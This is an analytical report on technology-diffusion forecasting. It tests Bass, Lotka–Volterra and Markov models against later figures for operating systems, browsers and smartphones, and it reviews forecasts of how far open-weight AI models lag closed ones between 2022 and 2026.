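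### New rivals and new generations

A late rival can take customers from an established product, but it can also attract people to the whole category. Peres and colleagues describe a study by Mahajan, Sharma and Buzzell of Kodak's entry into Polaroid's camera market. The study estimated that Kodak took about 30% of its customers from Polaroid's potential buyers, but that about two-thirds of Polaroid's sales would not have happened without Kodak, because Kodak's entry expanded the market. Both figures depend on a model's estimate of what Polaroid would have sold alone. Krishnan, Bass and Kumar found that when new brands of minivan and mobile phone service entered several US states, sometimes the market's ceiling rose, sometimes imitation grew stronger, and sometimes both happened.

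Peres and colleagues generalize the Bass model to competing brands. A person's chance of adopting a brand depends on that brand's own p, how many people already use it and how many use each rival. If people respond to a rival's users exactly as they do to the brand's own, the brands' equations add up to an ordinary Bass model for the whole category. Many different splits between brands then produce the same total, so a good forecast of the category is little help in predicting which brand will win. Similarly, Gartner's 2011 smartphone forecast for 2015 was about a fifth too low on the total but ten times too high on Windows Phone's share.

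New generations of a product cause larger errors. In 1987 Norton and Bass published a model in which each generation has buyers of its own and also takes buyers from the previous one. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, a survey of Bass-type models, give its equations. For two generations, sales are

S1 = F(t1) × b1 × (1 − F(t2))

S2 = F(t2) × (b2 + F(t1) × b1)

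Here t1 and t2 are the times since each generation's launch, and b is the number of potential buyers multiplied by how often each one buys. Suppose the first generation has 100 million potential buyers who each buy one copy a year. Its successor arrives in year 5 with 50 million new potential buyers. Both generations have p = 0.03 and q = 0.38. The table shows yearly sales in millions.

| Year | First generation if nothing replaces it | First generation with a successor | Second generation |
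|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33 | 33 | 0 |
| 10 | 81 | 54 | 43 |
| 15 | 97 | 18 | 120 |

A forecaster who knew the first generation's p, q and ceiling exactly in year 5, but didn't expect a successor, would overestimate that generation's sales by half in year 10 and more than fivefold in year 15. Better estimates of p, q and the ceiling can't remove this error, because the first five years of sales contain no information about the successor. Firefox's smooth rise until early 2009 likewise gave no sign of what Chrome would do.

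A known successor is easier to forecast if it spreads at the same speed as its predecessor, because the forecaster can reuse p and q. Several studies found that p and q stay constant between generations, but Van den Bulte found that diffusion in general sped up by about 2% a year between 1946 and 1980. Stremersch, Muller and Peres tried to reconcile the two results in a study of 12 product categories. They found that later generations take off sooner because time has passed, not because the generation changed, and that growth after take-off stays about the same.

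### What the models hold fixed

Langrené and colleagues describe decades of work on estimating the Bass model's coefficients, but find that random variation has received little attention. Bass's original equation gives a single curve, while some newer versions add random shocks to adoption or to the counts, so they can forecast a range. Researchers have also tried estimating the coefficients with genetic algorithms, which repeatedly combine and alter candidate values and keep the ones that fit best. Work by Venkatesan, Krishnan and Kumar suggests that one such method gives unbiased estimates even from data that stop before the sales peak. Unbiased estimates are right on average across many products, but the estimate for any one product may still be far off.

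These refinements mostly leave three assumptions of the basic model in place. One is that the product stays the same. Bass's p and q do not change over time, so the model cannot represent a release that drives users away, as Firefox 4 drove away businesses in 2011. A later version, the generalised Bass model, lets price cuts and advertising speed up adoption, but a lower price does not raise the ceiling. Lilien and colleagues note that the ceiling does depend on price in other models.

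The basic model also assumes that a fixed number of people each adopt once and never leave. It was designed to count first purchases of durable goods such as televisions. Most forecasts of open source technology are about shares of yearly sales or current use, which can fall when customers leave. Peres and colleagues cite an average yearly loss of 26.2% of customers for US mobile phone companies in 2005. At that rate, a company keeps only 40% of its customers for three years. Bass's equation can't describe Symbian's collapse or the halving of Firefox's share, because F can only rise.

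Finally, to use these models, the forecaster has to know a product's rivals in advance. Lilien and colleagues recommend the Bass model for products with no close competitor, but every open source product in these forecasts had one. Lotka–Volterra equations and the Norton–Bass model include competitors, but only those the forecaster lists. Newer versions add random shocks, but these move adoption around its expected path and do not introduce another product.

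Adding detail about individual buyers has not removed these limits. Agent-based models simulate many people, each with a rule for when to adopt, such as buying once 15% of their acquaintances have. They can show how disapproval from other people blocks adoption, which the basic Bass model can't. But they need a lot of computing, and Langrené and colleagues say they are weak at quantitative prediction. Mustafin criticizes epidemic and Lotka–Volterra models for often leaving out scarce resources. Technologies that need the same inputs can hold each other back even if everyone wants to adopt them.

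## Diffusion models tested on browsers and operating systems

Four studies published between 2008 and 2017 applied diffusion models to desktop operating systems and web browsers. Three produced forecasts that can be checked against later counts. The fourth estimated how much add-ons raised the maximum adoption Firefox could reach.

### Windows, Mac and Linux as competing species

In *Competitive dynamics in the operating systems market* (2012), Lakka, Michalakelis and colleagues fitted Lotka–Volterra equations to the shares of Windows, Mac and Linux on desktop and laptop computers. They used 30 quarterly figures for each system, covering 2003 to mid-2010, from the visitor logs of the web-tutorial site W3Schools. They chose W3Schools because it had the longest series, although it showed about four percentage points more Linux and four less Windows than general surveys did.

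A genetic algorithm searched for the 12 coefficients that best matched the data. With L, M and W as the shares of Linux, Mac and Windows (1 being the whole market) and time in quarters, it found

dL/dt = L × (0.21 − 0.01L − 0.39M − 0.20W)

dM/dt = M × (4.95 − 1.06L − 6.70M − 5.00W)

dW/dt = W × (3.14 − 5.28L − 3.26M − 3.09W)

The first number in each bracket is the system's unhindered growth rate, and the others show how much each system's share slows it. Linux slows Windows by 5.28 and Windows slows Linux by 0.20, so Lakka and colleagues concluded that users were moving from Windows to Linux and rarely the other way. They also described a "hidden" mutualism, in which Linux helps the Mac by weakening Windows, the Mac's main competitor.

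Comparing 5.28 with 0.20 exaggerates the imbalance, because the growth rate in the Windows equation is 15 times that in the Linux equation. Dividing each coefficient by the growth rate in its equation gives 1.68 and 0.95, which reduces the ratio from 26 to less than 2. The data can't show who switched, since Windows would also lose share if people bought Macs as extra computers.

According to the model, the market would settle at 81% for Windows, 12% for the Mac and 7% for Linux, with the gap to those levels halving about every nine years. Lakka and colleagues warned that their figures beyond five years showed only the direction of the market. The table compares the final levels, and the shares their solution gives for early 2016, with later counts. The 2016 counts come from W3Schools' *OS Platform Statistics*, with phones removed. The Mac figure for June 2026 comes from Linuxiac, rescaled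 in the same way as StatCounter's correction for Windows and Linux.

| | Model, early 2016 | W3Schools, March 2016 | Model, final level | StatCounter, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 86% | 83.1% | 81% | 72% |
| Mac | 8% | 10.9% | 12% | about 21% |
| Linux | 5.5% | 5.8% | 7% | 5.6% |

The 2016 comparison is the fairer test because the original data and the outcome came from the same website. The model was within about three points for all three systems, nearly six years after its data ended. A forecast of no change would have put Windows at about 88% and the Mac at about 7%, and the model's error was roughly a third smaller for each. That is a modest improvement, but few of the analysts' forecasts of similar length did as well.

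The 2026 comparison mixes two sources. If W3Schools' figure for Linux had stayed four points above the figure for computer users in general, the model's final levels among those users would be about 3% for Linux and 85% for Windows. Linux's actual share is higher than that, and Windows' is much lower. Apple gained the most, although its exact share is uncertain. WebTribunal's *Mobile and Desktop Operating Systems Market Share* put it at about 16.8% using StatCounter's later data, still above the model's 12%.

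Solving the published equations gives about 4% for Linux, 11% for the Mac and 84% for Windows, which doesn't quite match the published result. Rounding does not seem to explain the whole difference. In both results, Linux survives as a small third system.

Lakka and colleagues also modelled governments and companies moving their staff from Windows to Linux, using a coefficient, g, for the strength of the migration. With g at 0.01, the market settled at 72% for Windows, 19% for the Mac and 9% for Linux. With g at 0.08, the Mac overtook Windows, by 41% to 40%, and Linux had only 18%. In the model, a campaign for Linux mostly benefits Apple. The June 2026 shares of Windows and the Mac are very close to the result for g = 0.01. But Linux, whose growth was supposed to cause the change, has 5.6% instead of 9%, so the match doesn't support the migration mechanism.

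### Chrome's first two weeks

Within weeks of Chrome's launch, Brandewinder (2008) set out to estimate its long-term share of web traffic in *Gauging the potential of Chrome using the Bass model (part 1)*. Brandewinder first tried the method on an invented product whose share rose from 3.43% in March to 22.73% in October. The points lie close to a straight line, which makes it hard to guess where growth will stop, but a spreadsheet's search routine correctly found a ceiling of about 40%. The test was easy because Brandewinder had generated the numbers from a Bass curve, with no noise, and they ran past half the ceiling.

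Brandewinder (2008), in *Gauging the potential of Chrome using the Bass model (part 2)*, used Chrome's actual daily share of visits to one technology blog from 2 to 17 September 2008. The share jumped in the first few days, collapsed and then rose unevenly. When the Bass model was fitted to the full period, the result was that all adopters were independent and none imitated others, as if Chrome had reached its ceiling at launch.

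Brandewinder attributed the early spike to people who tried Chrome and then went back to their old browser. Brandewinder had done the same, returning to Firefox because Chrome did not support add-ons. Bass's equation assumes that nobody stops using a product, so Brandewinder dropped the first four days, a cutoff chosen by eye, and refitted the curve. The new ceiling was around 9%.

Chrome passed 9% of StatCounter's worldwide page views in mid-2010, less than two years after its launch. It reached a record 73.7% of desktop browsing in September 2025, according to EMARKETER's *Chrome market share Trends & Statistics*, about eight times the estimated ceiling. The forecast was further off than this comparison suggests, because Chrome had only about 1% of page views worldwide in September 2008, and the blog's readers used it at roughly nine times the general rate. Adjusted for that audience, the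 ceiling would have been about 1%.

The method had only 12 daily figures left to use, and the last five ranged from 5% to 14%. The estimate fell near the middle of that range, as one would expect from Van den Bulte and Lilien's work on short series. Brandewinder did not trust the estimate, and thought it no more reliable than the blog owner's gut feeling. Another week of data showing that Chrome's share had stabilised would have made Brandewinder more confident, but the estimate would still have been wrong.

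### Firefox and its add-ons

A complement is an application or add-on that makes a product more useful. A lack of complements held back desktop Linux and Windows Phone, but the basic Bass model leaves them out. *The Joint Diffusion of a Digital Platform and its Complementary Goods* (Hejazinia and Bruce, 2017) includes them in a model of Firefox's diffusion. It uses 1,686 days of data from 2008 to 2013 on the browser and 52 popular add-ons, small free programs that do things like translate pages.

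They changed Bass's equation in two places. The ceiling was no longer fixed but could rise with the number of add-ons available:

M(t) = M0 + κ × A(t)

Here A is the number of add-ons so far and κ is the number of potential users that each one brings. The coefficient p, for independent adoption, could vary with daily use of Chrome and Internet Explorer and with the work of the volunteers who review new add-ons. Each add-on had its own Bass equation, with a ceiling set at a fraction of Firefox's users and a rate at which people dropped the add-on.

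κ was positive and statistically significant, so more add-ons went with a higher ceiling. The coefficient for imitation, q, was not significant. Hejazinia and Bruce inferred that people chose Firefox for its add-ons more than because others were using it. This is plausible for a browser, which works equally well however many people have it. Use of Chrome and of Explorer each reduced adoption of Firefox, and faster reviewing increased it. In a simulation, a steadier pace of reviewing brought Firefox another 15 million users.

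People also stopped using add-ons quickly, at an average rate of 1.74% of users a day. At that rate, an add-on loses about 41% of its users in 30 days. A model that counts only adoptions would badly overstate how many people were using an add-on.

The finding about the ceiling is weaker than it looks. Hejazinia and Bruce had no daily count of Firefox users, so they estimated it by multiplying Firefox's market share by the number of computers on the internet, which was growing linearly. The number of add-ons could only rise. Two series that rise for six years tend to move together whether or not one causes the other. Hejazinia and Bruce tested for this kind of problem in the reviewing data and the release dates and found none, but reported no test for the add-on count.

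The study can't be scored as a forecast because it predicted only one day ahead, but its results do matter for longer forecasts. If complements limit a browser's share, forecasting that share also requires forecasting how many add-ons developers will write for the browser and its rivals. Firefox's catalogue kept growing while its share on StatCounter fell from about 32% in January 2010 to 20% in January 2014. By then, Chrome had add-ons too.

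### A table of switching rates

A Markov chain is simpler than a diffusion model. It is a table of the probabilities that a user of each browser will stay with it or switch to another from one week to the next, and it assumes that those probabilities never change. A browser's share next week is the share of all users who stay with it plus the share who switch to it.

In September 2010 the blogger exde601e (2010) used a spreadsheet to find the switching rates that best reproduced StatCounter's weekly figures. At these rates, Explorer kept 99.3% of its users each week, Firefox 98%, Safari 97.8% and Chrome all of them. Chrome also gained 0.1% of Explorer's users, 0.1% of Firefox's and 2.1% of Safari's each week. The table below compares the resulting forecast with the actual figures from SitePoint's *Browser Trends January 2012* (2012). The last column shows the error from assuming that shares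 would stay at their July 2010 level.

| | Forecast for end of 2011 | StatCounter, December 2011 | Error in points | No-change error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explorer | 44.2% | 38.7% | +5.5 | +14.0 |
| Firefox | 28.2% | 25.3% | +2.9 | +5.4 |
| Chrome | 20.8% | 27.3% | −6.5 | −17.5 |
| Safari | 4.4% | 6.1% | −1.7 | −2.0 |

The forecast was much more accurate than assuming no change, but Chrome had already reached 20.7% in June 2011, about six months earlier than forecast. exde601e had built the table to check an article's claim that Chrome would pass Firefox around the last quarter of 2011 if it kept growing at the same pace, and thought the growth was "nowhere near enough". *Chrome overtakes Firefox globally for first time* (2011) reported that Chrome passed Firefox in November 2011, as the article's simple trend had predicted and exde601e's more elaborate method had not.

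A year later exde601e checked the forecast and found that it had matched the actual figures for a couple of weeks at best. After that it underestimated both Chrome's growth and Explorer's decline, though it was fairly good for Firefox after six months. exde601e explained that the method evens out growth and decline until the browsers reach an equilibrium. With fixed probabilities, a browser that is losing users loses fewer each week because it has fewer left to lose, but people were leaving Explorer at an increasing rate.

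The table was also implausible. In it, Safari supplied about half of Chrome's weekly gain, though it had only about 4% of the market. At 2.1% a week, two-thirds of Safari's users would have moved to Chrome within a year, and users of other browsers would have replaced them. The spreadsheet's probabilities reproduced the totals, but many different patterns of switching can produce the same totals.

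Refitting the table with newer data worked better than extending the old one. exde601e's October 2011 version predicted Chrome's December share exactly. exde601e (2012) reported that this version was still close for Chrome and Firefox more than six months later, but about five points too high for Explorer after 30 weeks. In the spring of 2012 the figures became erratic, around the time StatCounter stopped counting pages that Chrome had loaded in advance. The forecast then changed depending on the week in which the calculation started, and exde601e declined to make a firm one.

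### The errors sorted by cause

The table groups the main forecasts about servers, desktops, browsers, phones and databases by the cause that seems to best explain each error. Several errors had more than one cause. Errors are in share points, and a positive number means the forecast was too high.

| Cause | Forecasts | Could a diffusion model have corrected it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudged ceiling or speed | Linux servers: IDC 1999 (second place, three to four years late), Dataquest 1999 (−7.5), IDC 2000 (+9), Gartner's 2005 revenue (too low), IDC 2004 (too high). Desktop Linux: *Prediction result* (+29), Maguire (+49). Chrome: Pingdom 2012 (+13). Android: Gartner and IDC (−18 to −57). Windows Phone: Gartner, IDC and Pyramid (+1 to +38). Half of proprietary databases converted (too high) | Partly. It could have shown a range of outcomes, but not which was right |
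| Missing entrant | Firefox passing Explorer: PC World (+23), Dotzler (three years early) | No |
| Shift to a new kind of product | Linux and Unix servers: Gartner 2006 (+3 and +6). Linux leading server sales by 2005–06 (ten years early or more). Symbian in first place: Gartner and IDC (about +30). Slower growth for proprietary databases (growth rose) | Only if the new product was already on sale |
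| Changed definition | Gartner's 9.1 million Linux deployments by 2005 and its 70% of new applications on open source databases (no comparable count for either) | No |
| Interested forecaster | Siemens on desktop Linux (+19). IDC's study for a Linux consortium (PCs, too high) | Partly. It would have exposed the assumptions |

Most of the errors came from misjudging a technology's maximum share or how fast it would spread, and diffusion models help most with these. Capping share at 100% would by itself have improved some forecasts. Chrome's worldwide share was 14.8% in December 2010 and 27.3% a year later, according to MarketingCharts. Fisher and Pry's substitution curve through those two points gives 46% for January 2013. The actual share was 38%, so the curve is off by about eight points, compared with 13 for Pingdom's forecast.

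But a curve with the wrong ceiling can be as inaccurate as a trend line. Maguire's forecast relied on two figures for Linux's share of desktops, 0.37% in December 2006 and 0.81% the following September. S-shaped curves with ceilings of 100% and 2% both pass through these points, but in mid-2014 the first reaches 91% and the second 2%. The actual share was close to 1.3%. Publishing both curves, instead of Maguire's single date, would have shown readers that nine months of data could not determine which ceiling was right.

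A range would have been useful for Android, because its actual share in 2012 was about midway between Gartner's April 2011 forecast and the substitution curve.

No version of the model could have identified Chrome as a competitor in early 2008. A forecaster can reserve part of the market for an unknown newcomer, but must use judgement to set the size of that share and the date of entry. Reserving a share can also make a forecast worse, as the share set aside for "others" did in the smartphone forecasts for 2015.

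Diffusion models for successive product generations can handle a shift to a new kind of product once it is on sale. Cheap x86 servers were common by 2006, so Gartner could have modelled companies replacing one Unix machine with several x86 servers. Modelling the shift to cloud companies that build their own servers would have required evidence of how much computing would move, and little was available that year.

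Changes in definition distort a diffusion model's results, because the model treats every change in the count as a change in adoption. A curve fitted to StatCounter's figures for desktop Linux in mid-2026 would have shown adoption growing rapidly, when much of the rise came from relabelled traffic and possibly bots.

A forecaster's financial interest is harder to deal with. Writing down p, q and a ceiling lets outsiders challenge each one. Siemens, for example, would have had to state that at least a fifth of large companies' PCs could run Linux, and say why. But a company that wants a high forecast can still copy its coefficients from a past product that produces one. Financial interest is also a poor predictor of error. Dotzler worked for Mozilla, yet by one measure forecast Explorer's rate of decline to within a point, while Gartner had no obvious stake in Symbian and was wrong by about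 30 points.

### Accuracy in technology forecasting generally

Studies of technology forecasting in general give some idea of whether these errors are unusual. Fye and colleagues tested nine features of forecasts and found that only the method and the horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were the most accurate overall. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the horizon on either side of the forecast date. About 38% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of those for eleven years or more.

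The open source forecasts had horizons of a few months to ten years, and most would also fail this test. The test allows an error of about three months for Pingdom's July 2011 forecast that Chrome would pass Explorer in June 2012, which was off by one month. It allows about 13 months for Dotzler's Firefox forecast, which was off by three years. It allows about a year for IDC's 1999 forecast that Linux would be second on servers in 2002 or 2003, but Linux reached second place in 1999.

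Kott and Perconti found much higher accuracy over much longer periods. They collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, from sources that included a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to score them from 0 to 1. The average was 0.76. Forecasts about technologies for gathering and handling information averaged 0.87, and forecasts about technologies with physical effects, such as guns and vehicles, averaged 0.65.

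The two studies measured different things. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had built and tested the system, sold it, or used it, even experimentally. They preferred this standard because adoption depends on markets as well as technology. By that standard, forecasts that office workers would be able to use desktop Linux by 2008 and that Windows Phone would be on sale in 2015 were correct, because it does not count the problems both products had after they were built.

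They also removed the forecasters' hedges, left out statements too vague to judge, and did not count important technologies that nobody had predicted. Kott and Perconti consider that last omission the study's most serious limitation. Under this method, failing to foresee Chrome would not lower the average score of browser forecasts.

Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, reviewed 100 forecasts that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made in 1967 for the rest of the century. A panel judged fewer than half of them good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers and communications were right. Albright's explanation, quoted by Kott and Perconti, is that computing power was already rising and its cost falling steadily in 1967. Trends like these help predict what computers will be able to do and roughly what they will cost, but are much less help in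 predicting whose product people will use. Someone who followed them in 2009 could have foreseen cheap smartphones, but would have had no reason to pick Android over Symbian.

The closest study to a test of adoption forecasts is by Halal, of the TechCast project, and is cited by Kott and Perconti. TechCast's experts forecast the year in which a technology would reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. For ten-year horizons, the average error was within about three years. But experts apparently also judged when a technology had reached 30%, and the forecasts did not cover which company's version would win.

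## Forecasts about open-weight AI models, 2022 to 2026

Since 2022, people have forecast how soon open-weight AI models would catch up with closed ones, how widely people would use the open models, and which company would lead. The forecasts were fairly accurate about when open models would catch up but poor about which company would lead.

### What open weights leave out

Developers of open-weight models usually keep the training data and code to themselves. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published a definition of open source AI that calls for openness about both. TIME reported that Meta's open-weight Llama models did not meet the definition, and that Meta disagreed with it. Llama would also fail the older definition of open source software, which requires a licence to permit every field of use, because its terms prohibit military use. Restrictions vary among other developers'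 models. The research organisation Epoch AI lists the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 as unrestricted and those of Google's Gemma 4 as restricted.

The missing data and code matter most when a developer changes its release policy. When Redis restricted its licence, other companies could continue developing the last open version as Valkey. Users of an open-weight model can keep the version they have and fine-tune it by training it a little further on their own data. But they can't build its successor the way the developer would, because they lack the data and code, and usually the money.

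Using a model also costs more than using most open source software. Linux will run on an old PC, but DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, which at one byte each would fill 671 gigabytes of memory, about 40 times what a typical laptop has. Generating each answer takes further computing, so many users pay a hosting company to run the model for them.

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study by Ben Cottier, estimated that generating 150 million words in a day with BLOOM, an open-weight model about the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, would cost about $240 in computing. Buying the same amount from OpenAI would cost $4,000. But the study also estimated that a very good computer science graduate would need about three months to set BLOOM up.

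### Forecasts that open models would catch up

Cottier also measured how long GPT-3's abilities took to spread. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, and Meta took 23 months to produce an equally good model, OPT-175B, whose weights approved researchers could download. Cottier presented this as history, not as a forecast, but applying the same lag to GPT-4, released in March 2023, gives a naive forecast of an open equal in February 2025. Llama 3.1 405B matched the first version of GPT-4 in July 2024, about 16 months after GPT-4's release and seven months earlier than the naive forecast.

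Cottier forecast, with 70% confidence, that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would on average publish less about their language models than in the previous three years. This came true. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size and the details of its training data, and Epoch AI can give only a "speculative" estimate of the computing that went into training GPT-5. Forecasters often score a probability by squaring its distance from the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Cottier's score is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, while a 50% forecast always scores 0.25, though one forecast can't show whether a forecaster's probabilities are generally sound. The lag shortened despite the greater secrecy.

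In May 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by a Google engineer, titled "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". The weights of Meta's first Llama model had leaked two months earlier, and volunteers were improving it quickly and cheaply. The engineer argued that Google's models were only slightly better than open ones and that the gap was closing fast. The engineer also predicted that people would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good, and called Meta the clear winner.

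Proprietary models had a large lead in 2023. In a later comparison by SemiAnalysis, Llama 2, which Meta released that July, scored 39.9 on a composite of benchmarks (standard tests of AI models), while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. The gap had nearly closed by December 2024, when an open-weight model, DeepSeek V3, was within 1.4 points of OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same kind of composite.

The prediction about payment has done worse, since closed models still took nearly three-quarters of spending on OpenRouter in November 2026. The engineer could reply that the condition was never met, because the best closed models have stayed some months ahead. That defence makes the forecast hard to test, because a small difference in quality may matter to buyers only on some tasks.

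In a July 2024 essay, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, expected Llama models to become ["the most advanced in the industry"] from 2025. He compared Llama to Linux, which started behind proprietary Unix systems and eventually overtook them.

Neither happened. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. According to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), the share of open-model use on OpenRouter that went to Meta's models peaked at 37.4% in January 2025 and fell to zero by August. In April 2026 Meta released a new model, Muse Spark, which Epoch AI lists as available only through a service. It scored slightly below the model OpenAI had released a month earlier.

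The comparison with Linux was a better guide to the general trend than to Llama. Use of open-weight models has grown enormously, as the comparison suggested. But Llama's future depended on Meta's strategy, whereas Linux has many corporate contributors and no single one can end its development.

In November 2024 Epoch AI reported that the best open models matched closed ones "with a lag of about one year", in the words of Cottier, who led the research. TIME's account added that the gap could shrink further if Meta released Llama 4 openly. The gap did shrink, and in October 2025 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, put the average lag at three months. Part of the drop may come from a change of method, since the 2024 report compared individual benchmarks and training computation and the later figure uses a combined index. DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers released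 the strongest open models of 2025, and Llama 4 contributed little to the change.

The October 2024 State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted that an open source alternative would surpass OpenAI's o1 "across a range of reasoning benchmarks". OpenAI had just previewed o1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. According to Fortune (2024), one of the report's main findings was that OpenAI's lead had eroded, with Llama 3.1 405B among the models that had caught up. State of AI Report's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics* repeats the wording of the o1 prediction.

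DeepSeek released R1 about three months later. Whether R1 fulfilled the prediction at that point depends on the test. In DeepSeek's own results, it was narrowly ahead of o1 on some mathematics and programming benchmarks and behind on a science one. On the overall index described below, R1 matched the level that closed models had reached 130 days earlier, in mid-September 2024, when OpenAI released the preview of o1. The stronger full version of o1 followed in December. By January 2026 the prediction had clearly come true, because Kimi K2.5 scored above o3, o1's successor, on Epoch AI's index.

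| Forecast | Trend | Leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| Cottier, 2022: leading labs will probably publish less | Right | None named |
| Google memo, May 2023: open models are closing the gap and people won't pay for closed ones | Right about the gap, but it took longer than implied; wrong so far about payment | Wrong (Meta) |
| Zuckerberg, July 2024: AI will develop as Linux did, and Llama will lead from 2025 | Right that use of open models would grow | Wrong (Meta) |
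| State of AI Report, October 2024: an open model will surpass o1 | Right, in 3 to 15 months depending on the test | None named |
| Epoch AI, November 2024: the lag could shrink with Llama 4 | Right | Wrong (Meta) |

All three forecasts that named a leader wrongly picked Meta. Gartner made a similar mistake in 2010, when it correctly predicted that open source systems would win most of the smartphone market but expected Symbian to lead.

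Meta's share of new derivatives, the models that people adapt from an existing one, peaked at 44% in August 2024, a month after Zuckerberg's essay. The decline that followed was an early sign that Meta's position was weakening, since Alibaba's Qwen family passed Llama in cumulative downloads about a year after the peak, in September 2025. Derivatives are the AI equivalent of new projects, which tend to change before the installed base does.

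The State of AI Report has since predicted that a major lab will release a leading model openly to win over the US government. Under the report's criteria, the model must be at or near the frontier, and the lab must explain its decision in terms of American competitiveness or policy. Few of the forecasts about Linux or Android had such clear criteria.

### How far behind open models are now

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured an open-weight model's capability lag as the time between the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high and the day the open model's weights became public. The scores come from the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which keeps the same scale over time.

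On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which a closed model had reached 177 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

The lag also depends on when it is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, and it grew by a day each day afterward because no better open model appeared. If the next one took four months to arrive, the lag would average about 124 days over that time, almost twice the lag at release. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since October 23 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Counting from that date, the initial lag would be 52 days.

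The estimated lag also depends on which closed model is used for comparison. Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B only 71 days behind at its release, although it took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. Raschka's chart starts in May 2024, about 71 days before that release, so it may leave out older closed models that had already reached Llama's score.

Even a careful index leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one model. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, a score of 151.6, with a range from 148 to 159. That range includes the scores of GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.5, which came out three days after Kimi K2.6. Taken at face value, the range implies a lag of anywhere from zero to more than eight months, though some of the uncertainty probably affects all the models alike. Averages are more reliable, and Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January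 and May 2026, up from the three months it had reported in October 2025.

Open-weight models lag further behind in cybersecurity. In October 2026 the best open-weight model for hacking tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimated a lag of four to seven months for two slightly older models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so the higher October figure does not show that the lag was widening again. Epoch AI's estimate also predates Kimi K3.1 Pro.

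Public benchmarks may make open models look closer to proprietary ones than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, or concentrate on the skills those tests reward. The lags may also differ because the private tests measure different abilities.

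Researchers don't agree on the direction of the trend either. The same analysis found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. *How far behind is open-source AI?* found that the gap peaked near ten months in December 2024 and then narrowed to between two and three and a half months. The second analysis relies on a single index, so it would miss areas where open models were falling behind.

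| Source | What it measures | Date | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Overall index, best open model | December 2026 | 3 |
| Raschka | Overall index, best American open model | December 2026 | 6 |
| Epoch AI | Overall index, average | January to May 2026 | 4 |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 |

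In mid-2026, Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, drew a straight line through the shrinking gap between open and proprietary models on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and found that it reached zero around December 3, 2026, the day of Raschka's measurement. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026), Dborin did not believe this result, because the same calculation on 18 separate benchmarks gave an average lag of just under five months that had barely changed. Much of the apparent catching up came from coding, where the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two.

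The actual lag on that day was 93 days, between the two forecasts. This was close to the 3.4 months that *How far behind is open-source AI?* gave for GLM-5.2, then the best open model, so a forecast of no change would have done better than either line. But the indexes differ, and the straight line came closer on its own index. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, ahead of every closed model except Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58.

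Many people had instead expected the gap to widen, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have far more money and computing power than the open developers. Nathan Lambert suggests in his newsletter, Interconnects, that a model's performance may rise only with the logarithm of the computing power used to train it. On that rule, going from 10 to 100 units of computing power brings the same improvement as going from 1 to 10. A lab with ten times its rival's computing power would then keep the same lead unless that multiple grew.

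### Downloads, tokens, spending and research papers

Capability lags don't measure how much people use open models. Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. They count every request for a model's files as a download, including requests by automated programs, and removed unusual spikes from the data before mid-2025.

By March 2026 total downloads of these models, including automated downloads, had reached about 2.04 billion, six times the total a year earlier. Chinese models accounted for 1.15 billion, of which Qwen had 942 million. American models had 723 million and European models 163 million.

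These numbers are a poor measure of how much the models are used. An automated test that fetches a small model every hour adds about 720 downloads a month, while a hosting company can download DeepSeek-R1 once and serve thousands of customers. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, far smaller than those near the frontier, account for about three-quarters of all downloads.

Publishers' own download counts can also differ from other counts. In 2024, Meta announced nearly 350 million downloads of its Llama models (Björkegren 2026, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*). Lambert and Brand's total was still only 324 million in September 2025.

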